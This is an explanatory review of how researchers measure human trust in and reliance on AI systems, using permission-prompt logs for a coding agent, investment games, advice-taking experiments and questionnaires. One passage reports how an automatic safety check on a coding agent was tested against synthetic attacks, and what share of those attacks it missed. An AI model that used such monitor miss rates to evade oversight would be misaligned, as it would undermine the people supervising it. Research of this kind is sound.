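# Behavioural measures of trust in and reliance on AI systems

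## What is measured when people trust an AI system

Researchers who study trust in AI systems examine how much people are willing to depend on software they cannot fully check, and whether depending on it benefits them. They can ask people directly, usually with a questionnaire, or use behavioural measures, which record what people do, such as how much money they stake on a system, whether they follow its advice, which tasks they hand over to it and which of its errors they catch. Behavioural records need interpreting because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

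A software developer working with a coding agent shows the difficulty. A coding agent is an AI system that can run commands and change files on the developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A prompt shows the command, the developer clicks "approve", and the agent carries on. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of one such session, describes the fourteenth prompt for the same log-reading command, which appeared during a production release.

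When a developer approves an agent's command to read logs, the approval may express trust in the agent. It may also come from habit, hurry, or a sound judgement that the command is safe, since it only reads logs and the developer has checked it before. An observer sees the same click in every case and can tell the explanations apart only when something changes. A developer who clicks from habit would also approve a command that deletes a database, while one who reads each command would stop it. A developer hurrying to finish a release would start reading commands again afterwards. One who trusts the agent would presumably approve less after it had made a bad mistake.

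Behavioural measures of trust can be ambiguous even with large amounts of data. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Anthropic infers that many users approve commands by reflex. The higher rejection rate for plans gives this some support, though users can also reject a plan because it is not what they wanted. Anthropic also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% of commands are harmless, a flawless reviewer would approve 97% of them. The company also had an interest in concluding that users approve by reflex, because it published the figures to explain why, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans would by default replace these prompts with an automatic check.

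### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, even if that person cannot monitor or control them. (They had in mind a party that acts with a will of its own, and philosophers still dispute whether a machine can qualify.)

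Mayer and colleagues use the word "trust" only for the willingness to take a risk, not for the act of taking it. People can act as if they trusted when they do not. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Similarly, a developer may approve every command an AI agent proposes because she can undo the damage with last night's backup. She has little to lose, so she doesn't need to have an opinion of the agent. Mayer and colleagues also adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. A person who never considers the alternatives has only confidence, while trust requires a choice made despite possible disappointment. By that standard, a developer who approves commands by reflex is not showing trust, even if she is exposed to harm.

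*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea of trust to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It classes reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it.

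Reliance is the act of letting a system's output or action determine a result, and an observer can record it. Trustworthiness is the set of a system's properties that make relying on it beneficial in a given use.

Trust, reliance and grounds for reliance can each occur without the others. An operator who trusts an automated controller but has no time to engage it does not rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people can also rely on a system they trust little because they have to. Their employer may have chosen the software, for example. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew kept relying on the automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, when nothing justified doing so. They did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected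 automated controllers that could have helped them.

An AI system can be trustworthy only with respect to a particular behaviour that a person expects of it in a particular setting. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this expected behaviour a contract. A coding agent might keep a contract to write code that passes its tests but break a contract to leave other people's files alone. Asking whether developers "trust the agent" without naming the contract fails to distinguish between the two.

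Jacovi and colleagues distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded projects tend to have good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is good and never fails the user, because it would remain if someone broke the model and left the interface unchanged.

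The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted, which no single measurement can show, however accurate. The experiment needs time to work. Someone who trusts a system because it has given good results for a year has excellent grounds, but if a worse model replaces it, their trust can't fall until they learn of the new model's errors.

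### Users, developers and auditors

*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) analysed publications on trust in AI and found that they differ on who trusts, what is trusted, and on what basis. Users, developers and auditors depend on AI systems in different ways, so a measure that suits one group can miss what matters for another.

Users rely on an AI system's outputs. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical system's predictions. The physician typically sees the prediction before acting on it and can compare it with their own opinion. Relying on an output can also put other people at risk. When a loan officer relies on a credit score, the officer risks a default, while the applicant risks a refusal or an unfairly high interest rate and may have had no say in whether the bank used the score.

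Developers who use agents in their work rely on them for a long series of actions, many of which change something before anyone has looked at the result. According to Anthropic, developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. At that rate, a developer is more like a supervisor than someone weighing a piece of advice, and much of their reliance on the agent consists of not reading what it does.

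Auditors examine a system on behalf of other people. They may work for an outside testing organisation or for the company that built the system, and they rely on both AI tools and their own tests. Anthropic's figures illustrate both. To compare sessions with and without manual approval, the company had a model grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Anyone who uses the comparison relies on that model's grades. Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened its automatic check, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to this set of attacks and should not be read as the miss rate in ordinary use.

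Jacovi and colleagues observe that an expert can inspect a system and establish that it is trustworthy without trusting it, much as a teacher marks an exam without running any risk from the answers. But auditors can be misled by the test itself. A good result justifies reliance only if the test cases resemble those people will later meet and the score reflects whether the system upholds the contract they care about.

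### Ground truth

To tell whether someone was right to rely on a system, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of both the person and the system. For a diagnosis it might be the result of a later biopsy, and for a permission prompt it is whether the command would have done harm. A person overrelies on the system by following it when it is wrong, and underrelies by rejecting it when it is right. In the older literature on automation, roughly the same two failures are called misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when, and only when, that leads to the better result.

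Without the ground truth, a researcher can only count approvals. Researchers therefore cannot infer well-judged reliance from use, acceptance or delegation alone, according to *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments. They have to compare the behaviour with evidence about the system.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the correct answer is known. A person may accept a recommendation only because it matches what they already thought, so many experiments collect the person's own answer before showing the advice. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well, but Raees and Papangelis do not consider this appropriate reliance, which they say requires the user to tell good advice from bad. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for scoring that ability. Irlenbusch notes that people sometimes turn down an algorithm on principle,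 for reasons of dignity or to keep control of a decision. The term "underreliance" describes how such a refusal affects accuracy, not whether the person made a mistake by their own standards.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

Trust is an attitude, so researchers often measure it by asking people about it, but this method has well-documented weaknesses. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available methods, says that researchers must infer trust because they cannot observe it. Rating scales reduce trust to one number even though it changes during use, and newcomers to the field often write their own questions without checking what the answers measure. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that the experiments did not fully include the elements of trust, such as the participant's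 vulnerability. If participants have nothing to lose, the study may be measuring something other than trust.

What people say about their trust in a system can also differ from how they act on its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, who gave people information about an expert system (an early kind of advice-giving program). The information helped bring people's confidence in the system into line with its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, which a questionnaire alone would have missed.

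Studies that score behaviour against correct answers are fairly recent. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so this research provides little evidence about professionals.

Economists measure behaviour under incentives. Participants earn more if they rely on a system wisely, so their choices have financial consequences, unlike their answers on a questionnaire. Irlenbusch lists behaviours that such experiments record as proxies for trust, including taking advice, delegating, disclosing personal data and paying for a service. He also warns that these proxies can mislead. People became more willing to share personal information when they had strategic reasons to and could compare themselves with their peers, which could easily be mistaken for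 trust in whoever collects the data. An experiment can separate trust from the effect of incentives by varying the incentive while keeping the system fixed, or the reverse, but logs of ordinary use seldom allow this.

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher observes | Who is observed | Is the right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust games | How much a person stakes on a partner who decides what to give back | Participants, usually playing for money | No; the best stake depends on what the partner returns |
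| Advice experiments | How far a person moves from a first answer towards the system's advice | Participants in a study | Usually |
| Delegation experiments | Whether a person hands over a decision before seeing how the system carries it out | Participants in a study | Often, if the researcher scores both the person and the system |
| Planted-error tests | Whether a person catches a fault that the tester has slipped in | Professionals or paid testers at a work task | Yes, for the planted fault |
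| Usage records | Approvals, rejections, interruptions and settings | People using a product | Seldom |
| Tests of the system itself | What the system does in chosen situations | The system; no person need take part | Yes, as far as the answer key or grader is sound |

The permission prompt has already been measured in two of these ways. The 97% figure is a usage record from developers with real work at stake, and nobody knows how many of the commands they approved were dangerous. Anthropic also ran a planted-error test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt whose text had been changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. Because the command was known to be dangerous, the test shows that most testers made the wrong choice. But they were working in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so a developer on a live system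 might read more carefully.

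## Trust games with an AI system as the partner

Anthropic's paid testers had no code of their own to lose when they approved a dangerous command. Trust games avoid this problem by giving participants money that they can keep or risk on a partner. Economists devised these games for pairs of people. Other researchers have since replaced the human partner with a computer or chatbot and used the amount people risk to measure their trust in it. But people also risk more when they feel generous or enjoy a gamble, and the wording of the instructions can change what they do. Researchers have to separate these influences from trust before they can use the amount to measure it.

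### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced the version that most later studies copy, which they called the investment game. One player, the trustor, gets an endowment E and sends some amount s of it, possibly nothing, to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter triples the money on the way, so the trustee receives 3s. The trustee then sends back an amount r, which can be anything from zero to 3s. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so the trustee has no reputation to protect and the trustor has no way of punishing a trustee who keeps everything. The trustor finishes with

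E − s + r

and the trustee gains 3s − r.

Suppose the trustor has $10, sends $6 and gets $8 back. The $6 triples to $18 before it reaches the trustee. The trustor ends with 10 − 6 + 8 = $12, and the trustee keeps the remaining $10. If the trustee had returned only $5, the trustor would have ended with $9, $1 less than they started with. The trustor breaks even when the amount returned, r, equals the amount sent, s, which is a third of the tripled sum.

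If the trustee always returns the same share q of what arrives, then r = 3qs, and the trustor's payoff becomes

E + (3q − 1)s.

Each extra dollar sent brings back more than a dollar if q, the share the partner returns, is above one third, and less if q is below one third. A trustor who knew q and wanted only money would send everything to a partner who returns half and nothing to a partner who returns a quarter. To judge whether the trustor relied on the partner wisely, a researcher therefore needs to know both the amount sent and q.

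A trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. People rarely play this way. According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), a blog post about the original 1995 experiment, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, and they sent $5.16 on average out of $10. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that these trustors lost money on average, and that many later studies found the same. Judged by earnings alone, the trustors relied on their partners too much.

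Berg and colleagues also ran a second version of the experiment. According to EconPort, a website on experimental economics, each participant's instructions included a summary of what the 32 earlier participants had done. A trustor could learn from it that some trustees return nothing, or that sending $5 or $10 had brought a positive net return. Berg and colleagues conclude that such a history can strengthen the link between trust and reciprocity.

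Small changes in procedure affect how much people send. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that people sent less when payment was random, when they played in Africa and when they played with a simulated counterpart, while a double-blind procedure made no significant difference. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis with 84 games, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust to changes in the experimental protocol. A researcher who wants to know whether people trust an AI system less than a person therefore has to test both partners in the same experiment, under the same rules, rather than compare the average from an AI study with the $5.16 from 1995.

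### What else the amount sent picks up

Tripling makes sending money a cheap way to be kind, because the trustee gains three dollars for each dollar the trustor gives up. Researchers measure this kindness with a version of the dictator game in which the first player faces the same choice with the same tripling, but the second player cannot send anything back. Anyone who still sends money must have a reason other than expecting a return.

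Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, describe an experiment by James Cox in which separate groups played the two games. People sent $5.97 on average when the partner could send money back and $3.63 when the partner could not. If generosity and trust add up, $2.34 of the $5.97, or 39%, came from expecting a return. In another experiment, Chaudhuri and Gangadharan had the same people play both games and asked them how much they expected to get back. People who expected more showed a larger gap between the two amounts. This suggests that the gap is a better measure of trust than the raw amount. The control is also flawed, however, because in some experiments people's choices depended on which game they played first.

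The data from Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the motives are more complicated. Of 159 trustors who sent money, only 36% expected to get back more than they had sent. Yet differences in expectations accounted for most of the variation in how much people sent. Perhaps many people start out willing to give something, then adjust the amount according to how decent they think the other person will be.

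Sending money is also a gamble, so a cautious person may send little even to a partner they think well of. Standard tests of risk attitude, in which people make a series of choices between lotteries, have mostly failed to predict how much the same people send. A closer control is a lottery with the same payoffs and odds as the trust game, but in which no trustee makes a decision.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser used such a lottery in a simplified trust game, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi's review also covers. The trustor could take a safe 10 points or trust a partner, which paid 15 if the partner was trustworthy and 8 if not. Each participant named the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would take the risk. The experimenters already knew what share of trustees were trustworthy, and participants got the risky option if that share was at least their stated minimum. Someone interested only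 in average earnings would name 2/7, or about 29%, because 15p + 8(1 − p) equals 10 when p is 2/7. Participants demanded better odds from a human partner than from the lottery, and the researchers attributed this to a dislike of being betrayed.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning found the reverse. Their participants could keep $5 or take a chance on receiving $10 or nothing. When the chance of winning was 46%, making the gamble worth $4.60 on average, 54.3% took it if the outcome depended on a person and only 28.6% if it depended on a lottery. At 80%, the two rates did not differ significantly. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people dislike openly signalling distrust to someone, and a participant who only names a minimum probability does not have to do that. The safe options also differed, since keeping the $5 left the partner with nothing, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser's safe option paid both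 players 10. A lottery control is still worth running, but researchers need to match the lottery to their own game rather than use a correction for risk from another experiment.

The description of the game also affects how people play. In one experiment, players trusted more when the instructions called the other players "partners" instead of "opponents". In another, the anthropologist Lee Cronk told some Maasai participants that they were playing an *osotua* game, after a local bond based on giving freely to someone in genuine need. These participants sent less than those who were not told this, which a reader unfamiliar with the word could have mistaken for distrust. Comparisons between countries carry the same risk, since people in different places may understand the game differently.

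### Sending money to an AI trustee

The largest recent experiment of this kind tested the common worry that people will trust a chatbot too much if it seems human. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system. They chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes, in their own language, about everyday matters such as food.

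The researchers varied the chatbot's appearance and manner separately, which gave four versions. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex. It wrote informally, varied the speed of its replies and asked warm follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to a factual tone. Afterwards, each participant played one round of the investment game with the AI as trustee. Participants had 100 points, worth real money, and the experimenters tripled any points they sent to the AI. The researchers had not fixed the AI's response in advance. They told participants that nobody knew how the AI would decide and that it was motivated to maximise its own points.

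People rated the most humanlike version as more human than the least humanlike one, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, so the design had the intended effect. They also sent it more messages, but not more money. The average amounts sent to the two versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and equivalence tests ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (which most psychologists would call a small effect) or more. With about 600 people per version, this is good evidence that the humanlike features did not increase the average amount people sent across the whole sample.

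The instruction about the AI's motive limits how far the result generalises. A trustee that maximises its own points returns nothing, so a participant who believed the instruction and wanted money should have sent nothing to any version of the chatbot. Those who sent something may have doubted the instruction or wanted to gamble. The experiment therefore shows that a friendly manner did not make people discount an explicit warning about their partner's aims. Users of a commercial assistant usually get no such warning, and many may assume that the assistant acts in their interest, so a humanlike manner could influence them more.

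Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not include a human trustee, a dictator game or a lottery, so their study cannot show whether people trust AI systems less than they trust each other, or how much of the amount sent reflected trust rather than generosity or willingness to take risks. Random assignment mostly protects the comparison between chatbots, because generous people and risk-takers should be equally common in every group. It would not help if the humanlike version made people both kinder and warier, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers offer the simpler explanation that people may base their trust on competence and alignment with their goals, and the humanlike version did not seem better on either.

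The country results are weaker evidence. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbots, but Japanese participants reported less when the chatbot looked more human and kept its factual tone. The study had about 100 people per version in each country, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. They also never formally registered their analysis plan, because of an upload problem they discovered after collecting the data. Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the research while there. They state that the company had no part in designing or publishing the study.

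A single round measures trust before people have learned how the partner plays. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled as human and some as AI. A program controlled all six trustees, and each returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, which participants had to work out from experience. Trustees labelled human and AI with the same probability differed only in their labels and pictures.

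At the start, people invested equally in trustees labelled as human and as AI. Over the rounds, they came to invest more often in the AI trustees. After losing money, they were less likely to stop investing if the partner was an AI, but after a successful round the partner's label made no difference. A lower probability of return led to a steeper fall in investment in human trustees, but the probability had no significant effect on how investment in AI trustees changed over time.

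Tan and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model to find out what produced this pattern. Models of this type assume that a player holds an expectation V about a partner and revises it after each round:

new V = old V + α × (outcome − old V)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far a surprise moves the expectation. In a hypothetical example, if a player expects a return half the time (V = 0.5) and gets nothing back (an outcome of 0), the expectation falls to 0.3 with a learning rate of 0.4, and to 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.2. The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, a starting expectation, and a "temperature" that sets how loosely choices follow expectations. With AI partners, people had a lower learning rate for bad outcomes and a higher temperature, meaning that they chose more haphazardly or experimented more. Starting expectations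 and learning rates for good outcomes did not differ.

Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient, but one could equally call it slow to respond to evidence. The AI trustees behaved exactly like the human ones, so participants had no better reason to stay with them. Continuing to invest after a loss is sensible with a partner that returns money three times in four, but it can lose money with one that does so one time in four, depending on what a successful round pays. The higher temperature also makes it less clear that the extra investment reflects trust, since some of it may have come from people trying things out on an unfamiliar kind of partner. The game was also abstract, with labelled pictures for partners, which makes it very different from a developer's decision about whether to keep using an agent that has just broken something.

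Other comparisons between human and computer partners have produced conflicting results. In Johnson and Mislin's pooled data, people sent less to simulated counterparts. In a brain-imaging experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, people trusted a computer in 63% of trials and a human in 49%, though male participants accounted for the difference. The computer chose at random, but another person received whatever it earned as trustee, so participants could be just as kind to someone in the computer trials.

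Most studies do not arrange for a person to receive the AI's winnings. If nobody benefits from what the AI keeps, people lose generosity as a reason for sending it money, and on Cox's figures that may be the larger of their reasons. They could then send less to an AI than to a person while expecting the same return from both. Equal amounts could mean that people trust the AI more. An experiment could check this by adding a dictator game with the AI as recipient, or by giving the AI's earnings to another participant.

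### The trust fall game for machines

The investment game mainly tests whether people expect their partner to share, while people who use an AI system at work more often wonder whether it can do the job. *A review of experimental research on organizational trust* (2023), which covers 204 studies, found that experiments had largely examined trust in another's benevolence, and it calls for more work on trust in ability and integrity. Trust games with AI partners have the same emphasis. A person might send a chatbot nothing because they expect it to keep the points, and still let it translate a contract.

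Researchers designed the trust fall game to measure trust in machines, and named it after a team exercise in which one person falls backwards and colleagues catch them. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) describes two stages. Participants first watch or use a machine until they have some idea of what it can do. They then choose between relying on its answers to a set of problems and solving the problems themselves. The machine gains nothing by failing them, so the risk they take is that it is incompetent, which is closer to the risk that users of most software take.

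The game records a choice but does not show whether it was a good one. Miller therefore recommends deliberately varying the machine's quality, as in the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust suggests. A researcher might take a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and add random noise to make a worse copy. Participants get to know both versions, in an order that varies from person to person, and then choose one for each new task without first seeing its answer. If they have learned to tell the two apart, they should pick the better one more often.

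Miller wanted to test explanations of why a model gave a particular answer. An effective explanation should raise trust in the good version of the model and lower it in the noisy version. Miller adds that participants must have a task whose results the researcher can score, must know they stand to lose something, and must be free not to rely on the machine.

When people choose between two machines, someone who trusts neither still has to pick one, presumably the less bad, so the choice is a flawed measure of trust. Giving people the option of doing the task themselves solves this, but their choice then also depends on their confidence in their own ability. A participant who is bad at the task may rightly rely on a machine they think is mediocre. As in the investment game, the researcher needs to know how well each alternative would have performed, including the participant working alone.

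### Questionnaires and games

Most studies of trust in AI use questionnaires rather than games. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust this way. The most popular questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust. Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because ratings of the two sets had an almost perfect negative correlation, about −.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into a single trust score.

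Scharowski and colleagues tested whether that single score makes sense for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it performed badly. For example, the bad chatbot claimed the sky was brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The scale clearly distinguished good performance from bad, with average trust scores of 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

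The researchers then used factor analysis, which tests how many underlying quantities are needed to explain why answers to some questions are correlated. A model with one quantity fitted the answers poorly, and adding a second, so that trust and distrust were separate, improved the fit. The CFI, an index of fit, rose from .887 to .952, just above the usual threshold of .95. The RMSEA, an index of error, fell from .157 to .103 but should have been below .06, so even the better model did not fit closely. The correlation between trust and distrust was −.70, which is strong but much weaker than the original figure.

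Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to stop combining trust and distrust into one score and to report them separately. They imagine a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to supply scientific references, and so checks every reference. This user could score high on both trust and distrust. A combined score would put them in the middle of the scale, along with someone who knew nothing about the chatbot and had no opinion of it.

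The second quantity may be partly an effect of wording. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people often respond differently to negative statements, sometimes because they misread them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory still supports the distinction. The advice to keep the scores separate is sound either way, because researchers can combine them later but cannot recover them from a published average. The study did not test whether either score predicts behaviour, since participants watched videos and never had to rely on the AI.

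In *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025) measured trust over time with a single question, questionnaires and trust games. The 228 participants in their online experiment used a simulated AI system for stock-market investments. The researchers concluded that only the questionnaires detected changes in trust, while the games tracked changes in reliance.

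Part of that conclusion follows from Wettstein and colleagues' definition of trust as an attitude, under which any change in what people stake counts as a change in reliance, whatever caused it. In practice, the measures were not interchangeable, and a researcher who used only one would have missed something. The result for single questions also bears on the cross-country study, which measured reported trust with questions such as "How much do you trust the AI system?" If answers to such questions change little when trust changes, the lack of an overall effect on reported trust is less informative than the lack of an effect on the points sent.

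Research on trust between people has also not settled how well people's trust ratings match what they will stake. *A review of experimental research on organizational trust* states that attitudes and behaviour tend to converge, and cites a 2000 study by Glaeser and colleagues as part of its evidence. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi cite the same study for nearly the opposite point. Glaeser and colleagues found that a standard survey question, whether "most people can be trusted", did not predict how much people sent in the trust game, but did predict how much they returned as trustees. Questions about trusting strangers predicted the amount sent somewhat better, and in large German and Dutch samples so did questions about past behaviour. Ratings seem to predict behaviour best when the question resembles the situation, so answers to "Do you trust AI?" are probably a poor guide to whether someone will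 let a particular agent delete files.

### When the two disagree

Suppose a company redesigns a chatbot, and users rate it as more trustworthy but do not stake more on it. They may like the chatbot better without expecting better results from it, or they may expect better results but have too little to gain from acting on that expectation. Asking participants how much they expect to get back, as Chaudhuri and Gangadharan did, helps distinguish these explanations. If expectations have not changed, the higher rating probably reflects liking. If they have risen, the researcher should look at the payoffs and the participants' attitude to risk.

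If people stake more but their trust ratings stay the same, the extra money may have nothing to do with trust. The sums are usually small. The median bonus in the organisational studies that offered one was $6, which a participant might spend out of curiosity or kindness. A dictator game can test for kindness, and a matched lottery can test for a taste for gambling. Repeating the game with higher stakes would show how much of the spending was due to curiosity.

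Miller recommends collecting both behaviour and ratings, and does not regard either as the correct measure. He would not want an explanation that made people rely more on a system they said they distrusted. Their stated distrust could be the first sign of a fault, or they could be relying on the system only because they had no alternative. Researchers who want to predict how people will act should give more weight to behaviour, if the game resembles the real task. To change how people act, they also need ratings and reasons, because a user who avoids a system out of distrust needs different help from one who finds it slow.

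Even when ratings and stakes agree, the trust may be unwarranted, as when a user judges the system by its polished interface. Varying the partner's quality, as Tan and colleagues did with their return probabilities, tests both measures. If ratings fell after the system got worse but people kept staking as much as before, that would mean people had noticed the problem but not acted on it.

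## Experiments on following AI advice

People who consult an AI system often already have some view of the answer and must decide how much to let the system change it. Trust games do not capture this decision, because the trustor has no initial answer to revise. Psychologists study it with the judge-advisor system, a design they first used to study advice between people. The participant is the "judge", who makes the final decision, and the "advisor" is another person or, in newer studies, a machine.

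### First answer, advice, final answer

The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers the same question again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

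Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a count of final answers that match the AI's includes those of people who agreed with it from the start. If 75% of first answers matched the AI's and 80% of final answers did, few people switched to the AI's answer.

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

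(final − first) / (advice − first)

If a participant first answers 40, receives the advice 60 and then answers 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people tend to give advice less weight than their own judgement, which means a weight below 0.5 on this scale.

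The formula fails when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. It also gives strange results when the two are close. A participant who starts at 40, receives the advice 41 and ends on 43 scores 3, although they barely changed their mind. The score is negative when a participant moves away from the advice, so one who starts at 40, receives the advice 60 and drops to 35 scores −0.25.

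Researchers drop or trim these cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, excluded rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. When the researchers instead fitted one weight per adviser to the pooled rounds, both weights were 0.55. The 95% confidence interval for the personal AI was wide, from 0.36 to 0.70. Still, the choice of method matters, so a weight of 0.41 in one study and 0.55 in another need not mean that people behaved differently.

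Trimming also gives participants who move away from the advice, perhaps because they think the source is bad, the same score as those who ignore it. Advice that agrees with a participant's first answer can still make them more certain of it or lead them not to check it. The weight of advice does not measure these effects, which is one reason to collect confidence ratings as well.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers use the switch rate, which is how often participants change to the advisor's answer when it contradicts their first answer. Like the weight of advice, it cannot use cases in which the advice matched the first answer. It also misses partial movement, such as when a participant goes from 95% sure to 55% sure of the same answer.

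Some people would switch without any advice, because they were guessing the first time. Jones, Wong and colleagues corrected for this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a set of experiments in which people discussed two-option questions with a chatbot. If c is a participant's confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers put the chance of a random switch at

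(1 − c) / 2

Under the formula, a participant with no confidence would switch half the time, and one who was certain would never switch. At a confidence of 0.2, the formula gives a switch rate of 40%, so an observed rate of 60% would be only 20 percentage points higher than expected.

The switch rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions. In the first two of these experiments, the researchers chose questions that participants were unsure about, and participants switched to the chatbot's answer 84% of the time. In the third, the researchers chose the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the switch rate was 42%. A single switch rate is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive a chatbot is in general.

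### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Early work on advice from algorithms produced two findings that seem to conflict. In the first, reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants whether their pay should depend on the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

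In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. This differs from earlier findings of algorithm aversion partly because, as Logg and colleagues note, the influential experiments on aversion measured what people did after seeing an algorithm err. People who have never seen an algorithm fail can judge it only by its reputation, which may be very good.

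The two teams also asked for different kinds of decision. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one forecaster, while Logg and colleagues let participants combine the advice with their own answer and measured the weight of advice. A participant who gives a weight of 0.4 to an algorithm's advice and 0.3 to another person's prefers the algorithm's, but gives more weight to their own opinion than to either. That participant might reject the algorithm if they had to choose between it and themselves.

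The follow-up study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) suggests that people reject algorithms partly because the choice is all-or-nothing. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and they were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some apparent distrust may therefore be a wish to keep some control.

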